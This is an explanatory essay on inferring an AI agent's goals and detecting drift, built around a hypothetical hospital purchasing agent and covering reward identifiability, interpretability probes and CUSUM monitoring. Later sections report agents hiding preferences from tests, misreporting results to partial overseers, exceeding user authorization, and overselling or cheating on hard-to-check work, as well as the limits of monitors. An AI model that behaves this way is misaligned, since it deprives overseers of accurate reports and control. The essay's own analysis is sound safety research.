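On day 20 the purchasing agent starts buying more disposable gloves than the wards use. By day 50 it has filled the glove shelves, which hold 40 days' supply. The agent may have forecast a shortage, or it may have learned to prefer full shelves, perhaps because well-stocked days tended to earn high scores in training. The manager has a record of every order but still cannot tell which explanation is right.

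In the trading simulation, researchers could infer an agent's goal from its purchases because they had designed every stock to suit one of two known goals. Nobody has sorted the hospital's orders in this way. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward behind an agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several rewards often fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited, in which case the reward is not identifiable.

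### Different rewards with the same best policy

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it changes no decision in any environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability. They include the case of an agent whose reward is the same everywhere, which could behave in any way because every action is equally good. The more serious problem, which they call experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

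Potential shaping is a way to construct such rewards. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Suppose an agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. If Φ is bounded, the discounted sum of these extra rewards depends only on the starting state, because the other terms cancel. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment, provided the agent's discount factor is γ.

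Suppose Φ is 10 euros for each box of gloves in the store, and γ is 0.99. Buying a box then adds 9.90 euros to the day's reward, each further day on the shelf subtracts 10 cents, and using the box subtracts 10 euros. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero, whether a nurse uses the box tomorrow or in three months. The agent therefore buys the same gloves as it would under the plain formula, even though this formula seems to reward it for filling the hospital's shelves.

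### What a second discount factor or setting adds

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that receives the same shaped reward values the 9.90 euros in full but barely counts the 10 euros it will lose later. For a box bought 30 days before use, the additions no longer cancel, and the agent gains about 8.62 euros. If a box costs 5 euros, buying it 30 days early instead of on the day costs this agent about 4.79 euros in discounted terms, so it fills the shelves. Under the plain formula, it would wait. The two rewards therefore lead to opposite behaviour at this discount factor, although they were indistinguishable at the earlier one.

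Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this into a general theorem. They assume an agent that chooses somewhat at random and takes better actions more often. Formally, it maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose size is λ. The frequencies of its actions therefore reveal how much better one action is than another. Even so, for any values v that an observer cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy π:

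r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

The last two terms are potential shaping again, with Φ = −v. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 20 numbers, leaving the other 10 free.

Their second theorem says when a further set of observations removes this freedom. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, or different transition probabilities. The observer knows these and λ, and has seen enough to know both policies. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the equation

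w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[ w₁(s′) ] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[ w₂(s′) ], for every state and action,

holds only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. In other words, no change to the reward may be invisible in both cases, apart from adding the same number everywhere. Watching an agent at one horizon, in one setting, may therefore never be enough to determine its reward, however long the observer watches.

The two cases must also differ enough for the estimates to be usable. Suppose a box on the shelf gives the agent a reward x today and prevents a loss y tomorrow, with no later effects. Buying it is worth x + γy, and the agent's action frequencies determine only this sum. A second discount factor gives a second equation, which makes it possible to solve for both x and y. If x is 2, y is 10 and λ is 10, then after 200 decisions at each of the discount factors 0.99 and 0.9, the estimate of y has a standard error of about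 26, too large for the estimate to be of any use. With 0.99 and 0.5, the standard error drops to about 4.6. Cao and colleagues warn of this sensitivity to estimation error.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces the condition with an equivalent one that is easier to check, based on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. It also proves that if part of the state develops regardless of the agent's actions, no number of agents observed in any number of settings is enough to identify the reward. In the hospital, influenza is such a variable. An agent could gain or lose 100 points for every day of an epidemic and place the same orders either way, because it cannot affect the epidemic. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent has no power over the variable, but it would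 matter if the agent later gained some influence over, say, the vaccination programme.

Amin and Singh reach a more hopeful conclusion because they let the experimenter choose any rules for how actions change the state, so nothing has to stay beyond the agent's control. A small number of well-chosen environments then removes all the experimental unidentifiability, assuming the agent acts optimally in each one. A hospital can approach this freedom to choose the rules only in simulation.

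A hospital could also settle for knowing only part of the agent's reward. Rolland and colleagues show that one can sometimes predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without identifying its reward exactly, and that the reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of a few known features. The manager might assume that only spending, shortages and full shelves matter to the agent, so that she has just three weights to estimate. If the agent also cares about something not on her list, she will get the weights wrong.

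The discount factor is hard to change on its own in practice. The theorem requires two agents with the same reward, but retraining the purchasing agent to look less far ahead may also change its learned goal. A language model agent has no discount factor that anyone can adjust while keeping everything else fixed. Changing the environment is therefore more realistic for most deployed agents.

### Beliefs that look like goals

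All these theorems assume that the observer knows what the agent expects its actions to lead to, but the manager doesn't know this. An agent that sees a 20 per cent chance of needing an extra box, and counts a shortage as a loss of 40 euros, will pay up to 8 euros for the box. So will an agent that sees a 2 per cent chance and counts a shortage as a loss of 400 euros. The manager can infer only the product of the probability and the loss from the purchases. A more pessimistic forecast and a stronger aversion to shortages can therefore produce the same orders at every price.

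In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) try to infer beliefs and preferences together. Their agents walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. In one example, Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café although a shorter one exists. The short route passes a doughnut shop, so she may be avoiding a temptation that she expects to give in to. The long route passes a noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, she may instead have taken the same route because she wanted noodles and did not know it was closed.

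The method describes an agent by its preferences, its beliefs, how steeply it discounts, whether it foresees its own changes of mind, and how randomly it acts. Writing θ for this whole description, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The result is a set of explanations, each with a probability. In another example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model that assumes the agent is consistent over time implies that it prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café and gave in to temptation twice. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54 per cent also thought it preferred the café, a narrow majority that supports the model.

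For the gloves, such a method would probably assign substantial probability to two explanations, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single wrong answer. But how it divided the probability between them would depend heavily on the prior P(θ), and the method can find only the false beliefs and biases that its designers included.

Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs also limits how well its actions can be predicted. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that even when an agent is competent and acts optimally, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in new environments. Two agents that act alike in familiar situations can act differently in unfamiliar ones if their world models differ.

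### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation is not enough to identify an agent's goals from its behaviour. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. If nothing is known about the planner, any reward fits any policy, because some planner always turns that reward into that policy.

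These accounts of the purchasing agent all fit every order it has placed:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well, with some biases | Supplied wards at low cost |
| Outputs this policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Plans well, with some biases, but for the opposite of its reward | Empty shelves and high spending |

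Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The second and third accounts need almost nothing more, so they are among the simplest possible. The last account differs from the first by only two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants supplied wards from one that wants empty shelves and plans backwards. The account that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the second and third, because it has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes.

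The last step is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also write about people, whose planning nobody designed. Developers know much more about an AI agent, because they know what they trained it on and can test its skill on tasks with a clear answer. An agent that plans competently everywhere else is therefore unlikely to plan backwards about gloves. But this reasoning assumes something about the planner that observing the glove orders did not establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they do not think inference is hopeless once somebody supplies a few good ones.

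The planner also includes how the agent discounts future rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent with hyperbolic discounting that buys a gym membership intending to exercise, but goes home once it reaches the gym. An observer who assumed a fixed discount factor might conclude that the agent likes owning memberships.

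Behaviour can leave an agent's reward ambiguous even when its true discount function is known. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment with runs of limited length, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but has a different best policy at a fixed discount factor γ. This holds unless the observed agent discounts the next step by exactly γ. For example, the shaped glove reward leads to the same behaviour as the plain one at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9. An inferred reward that works at one horizon can therefore fail at another, as with the reward for negotiation.

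### Testing the glove stockpile

The manager can do more than watch. Suppose a box costs 5 euros, and an extra one is worth 8 euros to the agent under either explanation. If the agent expects a shortage, the 8 euros come from a 20 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 40. If it prefers full shelves, they come from the box being there. Four tests would have these results:

| Test | Agent that expects a shortage | Agent that prefers full shelves |
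|---|---|---|
| Raise the price to 9 euros | Stops buying | Stops buying |
| Show it good evidence that the chance is only 5 per cent | Stops buying | Keeps buying |
| Offer free boxes of expired gloves | Declines | Accepts |
| Offer a reserve at the supplier's warehouse for 2 euros a box | Accepts | Declines |

The price test shows how much the agent values a box, but not why. The evidence about supply changes only the forecast, and it lowers the value of a box to 2 euros for an agent that was worried about a shortage. The other two offers help show whether the agent wants to protect the wards or keep the shelf full, because expired gloves would only fill the shelf and a reserve elsewhere would only protect the wards.

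None of these tests is conclusive by itself. An agent that distrusts the evidence will keep buying, so it will look as if it prefers full shelves. An agent whose reward formula counts every box, usable or not, may accept expired gloves because of misspecification, as with the recalled saline. An agent could also have both motives. Running several tests that fail for different reasons is more informative than repeating one test.

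A capable agent might also recognize a test and decline the expired gloves to hide a preference for full shelves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this possibility as one reason monitoring behaviour may not be enough to guarantee alignment. With today's purchasing agents, a confusing result seems more likely to come from a false forecast or a badly written reward.

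Tests work by creating a situation in which the two goals call for different actions. Without one, further observation is useless. Suppose goal A is to hold 40 days of gloves and goal B is to fill all the available space. The shelves hold exactly 40 days' supply until day 60, when the hospital opens a second storeroom. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | conduct) / P(B | conduct) = [ P(conduct | A) / P(conduct | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ]

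Until day 60, each order is equally likely under either goal, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If the manager thought on day 1 that goal A was nine times as likely as goal B, she should still think so on day 59. Orders from a thousand other hospitals with the same shelves would give her no more information. From day 60 the orders differ, although she may need some time to be sure that they do.

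She could reveal the difference sooner by lending the agent an extra shelf on day 10, or by simulating one, but only if it occurs to her that space might matter. A far-sighted agent that knows about the new storeroom might also reveal goal B early, by ordering extra gloves to arrive in time for the opening. A short-sighted agent would show no sign of it until the storeroom opens.

### Looking inside the agent

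Examining an agent's internal workings might separate its forecasts from its goals when its behaviour cannot. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model encoded in its policy. If researchers could extract that model, they would know what the agent expects, which would remove one of the unknowns. But the proof covers only fully observed environments and does not show how the agent uses the model.

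Arghal and colleagues looked for such a model in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent received a text map of a grid, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity what each square contained. A probe that could detect complex patterns identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. The maps were blurred, but the most likely positions they showed for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

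On average, about 58 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Many of these errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, which is the distinction the hospital needs to make.

The figure is not decisive, because the probe can misread the model and produce a wrong map, which some wrong moves will match by luck. The share of wrong moves that matched the decoded map fell to 37 per cent in the most maze-like grids, where fewer moves match by chance. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the moves, but this also made more moves count as correct.

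Plans were harder to read. Just before the agent's first move, a probe predicted that move correctly 66 per cent of the time. The best accuracy for predicting all of the first five moves was 7 per cent. This is well above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, but of little use for a plan that covers months.

It is also unclear whether the model relies on the information the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in all layers at once. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, had no effect. The experiment that made Qwen3 more or less patient did change the model's choices, but it shifted a preference in a chosen direction and did not show which goal the model had.

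Training a probe also requires examples with known answers. Arghal and colleagues had these because they had drawn the grids and knew what each square contained. The "goal" on their maps is a location given in the prompt, so finding it shows what the model represents about its task but does not rule out other goals. The clearest sign of a competing goal came from behaviour. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. To train a probe for such a preference, they would need some agents known to have it and others known to lack it, and labelling those agents runs into the earlier problem of inferring goals from behaviour.

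For the gloves, a probe for beliefs is therefore more feasible than a probe for goals. The hospital could show the agent many invented supply reports, only some of which point to a shortage, and train a probe to tell the two kinds apart from the agent's internal activity. It could then apply the probe on day 50. If the activity resembled that of an agent that did not expect a shortage, the forecast would be a poor explanation for the full shelves. The manager would still have to find out whether the cause was a preference for full shelves, an error in the reward formula or something she had not thought of.

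## How noise and late feedback delay detection

When the second storeroom opens on day 60, an agent that wants full shelves starts ordering more gloves than one that wants 40 days' supply. On day 61 the manager cannot tell which agent she has, because orders vary from day to day and one large order could be chance. More data will eventually settle this, though it could not if both goals produced identical records. The detection delay is the time between the start of a change in behaviour and a monitor's report of it, and it can easily be longer than the time left in the run.

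### Adding up small deviations

Suppose the agent's saline orders average 100 bags a day with a standard deviation of 10. The agent then drifts towards saving money, and its average order falls to 95. If the manager raised an alarm whenever a day's order fell below 70 bags, there would be a false alarm only about once every 740 days, but it would take about 160 days on average to catch the drift, because even the changed agent seldom orders so few.

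She would do better to add up the small deviations. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to do this in 1954, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM test. Let f₀ be the distribution of orders under normal behaviour and f₁ the distribution after the change. Each order x contributes

Z = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

which is positive if the order is more likely after the change than before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the theory, gives the rule for the running score:

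Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ)

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Because the score cannot fall below zero, months of good behaviour do not offset later evidence. This test detects the drift in about 29 days, with the same false-alarm rate as the 70-bag rule.

For normally distributed orders and a shift of δ standard deviations, each day adds δ times that day's shortfall, measured in standard deviations, minus δ²/2 to the score. For the five-bag drift, δ is 0.5, so an order of 100 bags lowers the score by 0.125 and an order of 90 raises it by 0.375. The score tends to fall by 0.125 a day before the drift and to rise by the same amount afterwards.

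Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how long the climb takes. If T is the average time between false alarms, a threshold of ln T is high enough, and

delay ≈ ln T / I

where I is the average contribution after the change. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old behaviour, and for a normal shift it equals δ²/2.

Suppose the hospital tests its orders for 50 essentials separately. Over 200 days that makes 10,000 daily tests, so a manager who can tolerate one false alarm per run would set T at 10,000. Its logarithm is 9.21, and the delays are as follows:

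| Drop in the average order | Drop in standard deviations | Delay by the formula | Closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bags | 1 | 18 days | 15 days |
| 5 bags | 0.5 | 74 days | 49 days |
| 2.5 bags | 0.25 | 295 days | 153 days |
| 1 bag | 0.1 | 1,842 days | 605 days |

The formula becomes accurate as false alarms become extremely rare. At one false alarm per 10,000 days, it overstates the delay for small shifts, so the last column uses David Siegmund's refinement. By either calculation, the hospital would not find a one-bag drift within 200 days.

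A small drift can also do more harm than a large one before anyone detects it. By the closer approximation, an agent that underorders by five bags a day is about 245 bags short when the alarm goes off, while one that underorders by one bag a day is about 605 short. The hospital's run is too short for the smaller drift to cause that large a shortage, since one bag a day adds up to only two days' supply over the run, but an agent that ran for years could reach it.

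Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of T. According to the formula, ten times as many false alarms would shorten it by a quarter. No other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's. Lorden proved this in the limit of rare false alarms, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it holds exactly.

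Those proofs assume that the manager knows f₀ and f₁. Nobody knows them for a language model's behaviour, so practical monitors take longer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) defines the change as the point where a model begins to make something up. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the shortest delay theoretically possible is about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM test with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught, and a simpler detector took 31.

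After an alarm, the manager also has to find out what started the problem. With saline orders, she can look for the last day the score was zero. This is harder with language model agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM tests to agents as they work, cites an attempt to trace failures to their source that identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

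### When normal behaviour moves

Mei (2006) points out in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* that most research on change detection fixes the false-alarm rate for one given distribution before the change. A deployed agent seldom has such a stable baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the users, their prompts, the tools and the model itself among the things that can shift after release.

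If the wards start to need only 95 bags a day, a good agent will order 95, and the test will raise the same alarm as it would for a bad agent. If the wards' needs instead rise to 105 in the week when the agent begins to underorder by five, orders stay at 100, and no test on orders alone can detect the underordering.

The manager could keep the baseline current by comparing each order with the average of the past 30 days, but a baseline that adapts to legitimate changes also adapts to slow drift. If the agent lowers its orders by a tenth of a bag every day, after 100 days it is ordering 10 bags too few, yet each order is only about 1.5 bags below the recent average. The score of a test tuned to a five-bag drop will then tend to fall, and the manager may never learn of the drift.

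Alternatively, she could allow for a range of normal behaviour. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) describes tests for cases in which the distributions before and after the change are unknown and may vary over time, but stay within known sets. The test has to work for the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. If normal orders can average anything from 98 to 102 bags, and the manager wants to catch a fall to 95, the hardest case is a drop from 98. That drop is 0.3 standard deviations instead of 0.5, so the formula gives a delay of about 205 days instead of 74.

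She also has to guess the size of the shift. If she tunes the test to a five-bag drop and the agent underorders by two, the score still tends to fall after the change, and only a run of unusually small orders will set off the alarm. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows that the delay is then very long. It also shows that a wrong baseline can make the score rise before any change, in which case only a very high threshold prevents constant false alarms.

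Some earlier work concluded that a mistuned test has an infinite delay. *Many Steps into One* (2026) finds a flaw in that proof and shows that the delay instead grows as a power of T, which is much faster than a logarithm. In the example, the mistuned test takes about 350 days to find the two-bag drop, compared with about 220 for a test tuned to it. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer about doubles the well-tuned test's delay but quadruples the mistuned test's.

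The same difficulties appear in experiments with language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors on long dialogues, some with a scheduled drift and others meant to stay stable, but the stable ones also deteriorated. In most configurations, no threshold for one of the monitoring scores kept false alarms to 5 per cent. The other scores caught at most 11 per cent of the drifts within 33 turns.

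The researchers then removed this background deterioration, tuned their rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM test caught 6 of 18 drifts in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. Part of the delay came from the monitor's design, because it needed 40 turns of data before it could raise an alarm and the first change came at turn 34. The samples are small, but a hospital that tuned a monitor on one model and then switched to another could expect similar missed drifts and false alarms.

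### Results that arrive late or stay out of sight

So far the manager has seen each order on the day the agent placed it, but many results of an order appear much later. Suppose that from day 100 the agent buys cheaper tubing with a shorter shelf life, and that the hospital notices only when it throws away expired tubing 90 days later. Even if waste then rises by one standard deviation, the manager needs about 18 more days of data, so the alarm comes around day 208, after the run has ended.

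She could look at the expiry dates on new deliveries instead. If these move by only half a standard deviation, the formula gives a delay of 74 days, and she finds the problem on day 174. An early but noisy signal can therefore be more useful than a late, clear one if it is a good guide to the result she cares about.

The most important results are often rare as well as late. If the chance of running out of an item doubles from 1 to 2 per cent a day, a day without a shortage is still nearly as likely as before, so it provides very little evidence of the change. By the formula, the manager would need about 2,350 days to detect it. Even a quarter of that time would span almost three full runs.

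Human judgements are another scarce source of evidence. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few human labels with a model's predictions. In a test on a question-answering language model, the true risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, about 220 steps late. The method it was compared with, which did not use the extra predictions, raised the alarm at about step 530.

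An overseer who sees only part of the situation also faces more apparent noise. Suppose the error in predicting the agent's orders has a standard deviation of 10 bags for someone who knows how full the ward cupboards are, and 20 for the manager, who does not. The five-bag drift is then half a standard deviation for the first person and a quarter for the manager. Her detection delay is 295 days by the formula and 153 by the closer approximation, so if the drift starts on day 100, the run will probably end before she finds it.

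More seriously, the part she sees may be unrepresentative. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) study agents that learn from feedback from people who see only part of what happens. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that earns the best possible feedback but falls short of the best policy must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice some real performance to make good results visible, or both.

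The purchasing agent could, for example, leave ward shortages out of its weekly summary or pay for conspicuous emergency deliveries that the hospital does not need. If it leaves out the shortages, waiting longer will not help, because every summary without a shortage lowers the score of a CUSUM test, so the manager becomes more confident of a false conclusion.

### Consistent errors among scattered ones

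If the agent had the wrong goal from the start, there is no change for a CUSUM test to detect. The manager has to compare the agent's results with what she wanted and decide whether they miss in a consistent direction or at random.

Suppose each run produces one overall result, and the wrong goal moves the average result by δ standard deviations. If she accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding the bias, she needs about 6.2/δ² runs:

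| Bias in standard deviations | Share of the error that is variance | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 99% | about 620 |

Twenty-five runs of 200 days, one after another, would take almost 14 years. Twenty-five hospitals could do them at the same time if their agents and conditions were similar enough.

The middle column shows error incoherence, the measure from *The Hot Mess of AI*. The paper reports that error incoherence rises as models reason or act for longer. This could be because harder questions take more time, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different answers to the same question. Answers that took longer than the median were clearly less consistent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

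If variance makes up a larger share of the error in longer agent runs, a wrong goal becomes harder to detect as the agent gets more time to pursue it. Detecting it takes about 25 times as many repeated runs when variance makes up 99 per cent of the error as when it makes up 80 per cent.

Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. In the Qwen3 family, errors became more consistent on easy questions as the models grew and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, so they seem to have learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

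Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. The paper acknowledges that an agent cannot average actions it has already taken. But the hospital could have the model propose the day's orders 25 times before placing any. The average would show a consistent bias towards cheap supplies much more clearly than a single proposal.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they expect that when developers specify the training goal badly, the resulting bias will come to make up most of the error as models improve. The purchasing agent, with its hand-written formula, is such a case.

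The paper drew a lot of criticism, including the objection that error incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. A model that almost never errs can have a high error incoherence, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has none. The share can also give false reassurance when errors accumulate, because bias can be a small part of each day's error but most of the total. Suppose the agent underorders by one bag a day on average, with independent daily scatter of 10 bags. Variance makes up 99 per cent of its squared error on any one day. Over 200 days, the scatter mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 141 bags, while the bias adds up to 200 bags and makes up two thirds of the squared error in the total.

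Critics also doubt that length causes the inconsistency. Long arguments may be able to support more of the possible answers to a question than short ones can, in which case any model would show the same pattern. The comparison within questions does not rule this out, so there is stronger evidence for the correlation than for any explanation of it.

Critics argue that a model deliberately hiding a goal would behave well in tests, so its measured errors could look harmless and scattered. The paper responds that such a model would consistently reach the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But this bias would appear only if the model were measured in situations where it acts on the hidden goal. In other situations, the variance among its ordinary mistakes gives no evidence of that goal.

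In a revised summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error incoherence inconsistent, which fairly describes their results. They have also accepted that their measure captures consistency between separate attempts, not within one. An agent that settled on a different wrong goal in each run and pursued it throughout would therefore count as highly incoherent.

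The distinction matters to the manager because she has only one run, with 200 days of decisions. If the errors on different days were independent, she could detect a bias of about 0.18 standard deviations. But the agent carries its memory and context from day to day, so its errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two days' errors is 0.1, the 200 days contain only as much information about the bias as 9.6 independent days, and no run, however long, would contain more than 10 independent days would.

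The commentary *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure lumps together agents that lose track of information during long work, agents that fail to look for it, and agents with faulty values. It suggests restoring the relevant information just before the failed decision. If the agent then acts correctly, its values were not the problem. This resembles the experiment in which restoring a lost rule stopped an agent from breaking it. The commentary predicts that lost information explains most of the inconsistency in long tasks, which is plausible but untested.

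Growing variance could also be a useful warning. Osooli (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, proposes it as an early sign of deception in strong models that learn from weaker ones. The hospital might at least be able to use it to identify which of the agent's decisions need a closer look.

### Failures that only a whole run shows

Developers who test an agent before release have less time to observe it than its users will. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not caught. It persisted where earlier models would have given up, and sometimes went beyond what its users had authorized. OpenAI paused access to it.

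Many existing safeguards judged one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A hospital's purchasing agent could do something similar by cancelling contracts with backup suppliers one after another. Each cancellation saves money, and the early ones leave several alternatives, but by the end the hospital depends on one company. A monitor that checks each cancellation separately might not raise an alarm.

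OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Users can now inspect long sessions more easily. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

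The account is valuable because it concerns real work, unlike most experiments on goal drift. But it comes from the company that built the model, contains no failure rates, and relies on replays that do not always reproduce the original behaviour. A few weeks without a reported failure are also weak evidence, especially since OpenAI would probably rely on the same monitor to detect a new one. The company set the monitor conservatively at first and has since tuned it to interrupt users less. Such tuning risks slower detection, as in the CUSUM test, unless the monitor also gets better at recognizing real problems.

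*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduces the Intent Drift Score, a single number that combines the meaning, structure and timing of a whole dialogue to measure how far it has moved from what the user wanted. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, so it remains practical for contexts of a million tokens. The score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detects drift significantly earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures of word overlap.

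BLEU and ROUGE are easy baselines to beat, since they were never meant to detect drift. A correlation also does not show how often the score would raise a false alarm. The score is prefix-monotone, meaning it never falls as the dialogue gets longer. This makes it stable, but an agent that strays and then corrects itself keeps its high score. If harmless deviations also raise the score, a long enough run may exceed any fixed threshold. The CUSUM score avoids this by falling back to zero during normal behaviour.

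Researchers need long tasks to test how well any such monitor works, and these are scarce even for measuring ability. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about three and a half hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

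Good long tasks take a lot of work to create, because somebody has to design them and measure how long people take to finish them. With only ten tasks of a given length, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Even a sixteen-hour task covers only two working days. A test of whether an agent finishes a task also may not show whether it followed its instructions along the way.

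### Work that is hard to check

Even a long test is little use if nobody can judge the result. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on difficult projects that ran for a long time without supervision. The models frequently oversold their work, played down problems and stopped before they had finished, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. A project would seem to be going well, and he would realize only later how little the model had achieved.

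In one case, a model had built a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a tidy sample without comment. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. The model could recognize the problem all along, so detection was delayed until he thought to ask.

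Having a second model review the work helped, but the first model's write-ups often misled the reviewer. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for, but this requires someone to anticipate the cheating. He also found that review scores could be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

When cheating improves a run's review, choosing the best-reviewed run from a larger group can make it more likely that the chosen run cheated. If one run in ten cheats and a cheating run always gets the best review, a hospital that has four agents draw up purchasing plans and keeps the best-reviewed plan will choose one from a cheating run 34 per cent of the time. With ten agents, the figure rises to 65 per cent.

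These are Greenblatt's own observations, mostly of one company's models, and he notes that his work is unusually likely to bring out such behaviour. It is also often unclear whether a model was misaligned or not capable enough. Greenblatt does not think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal or sabotaging his work. He suspects that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade, which would make this a case of misspecification.

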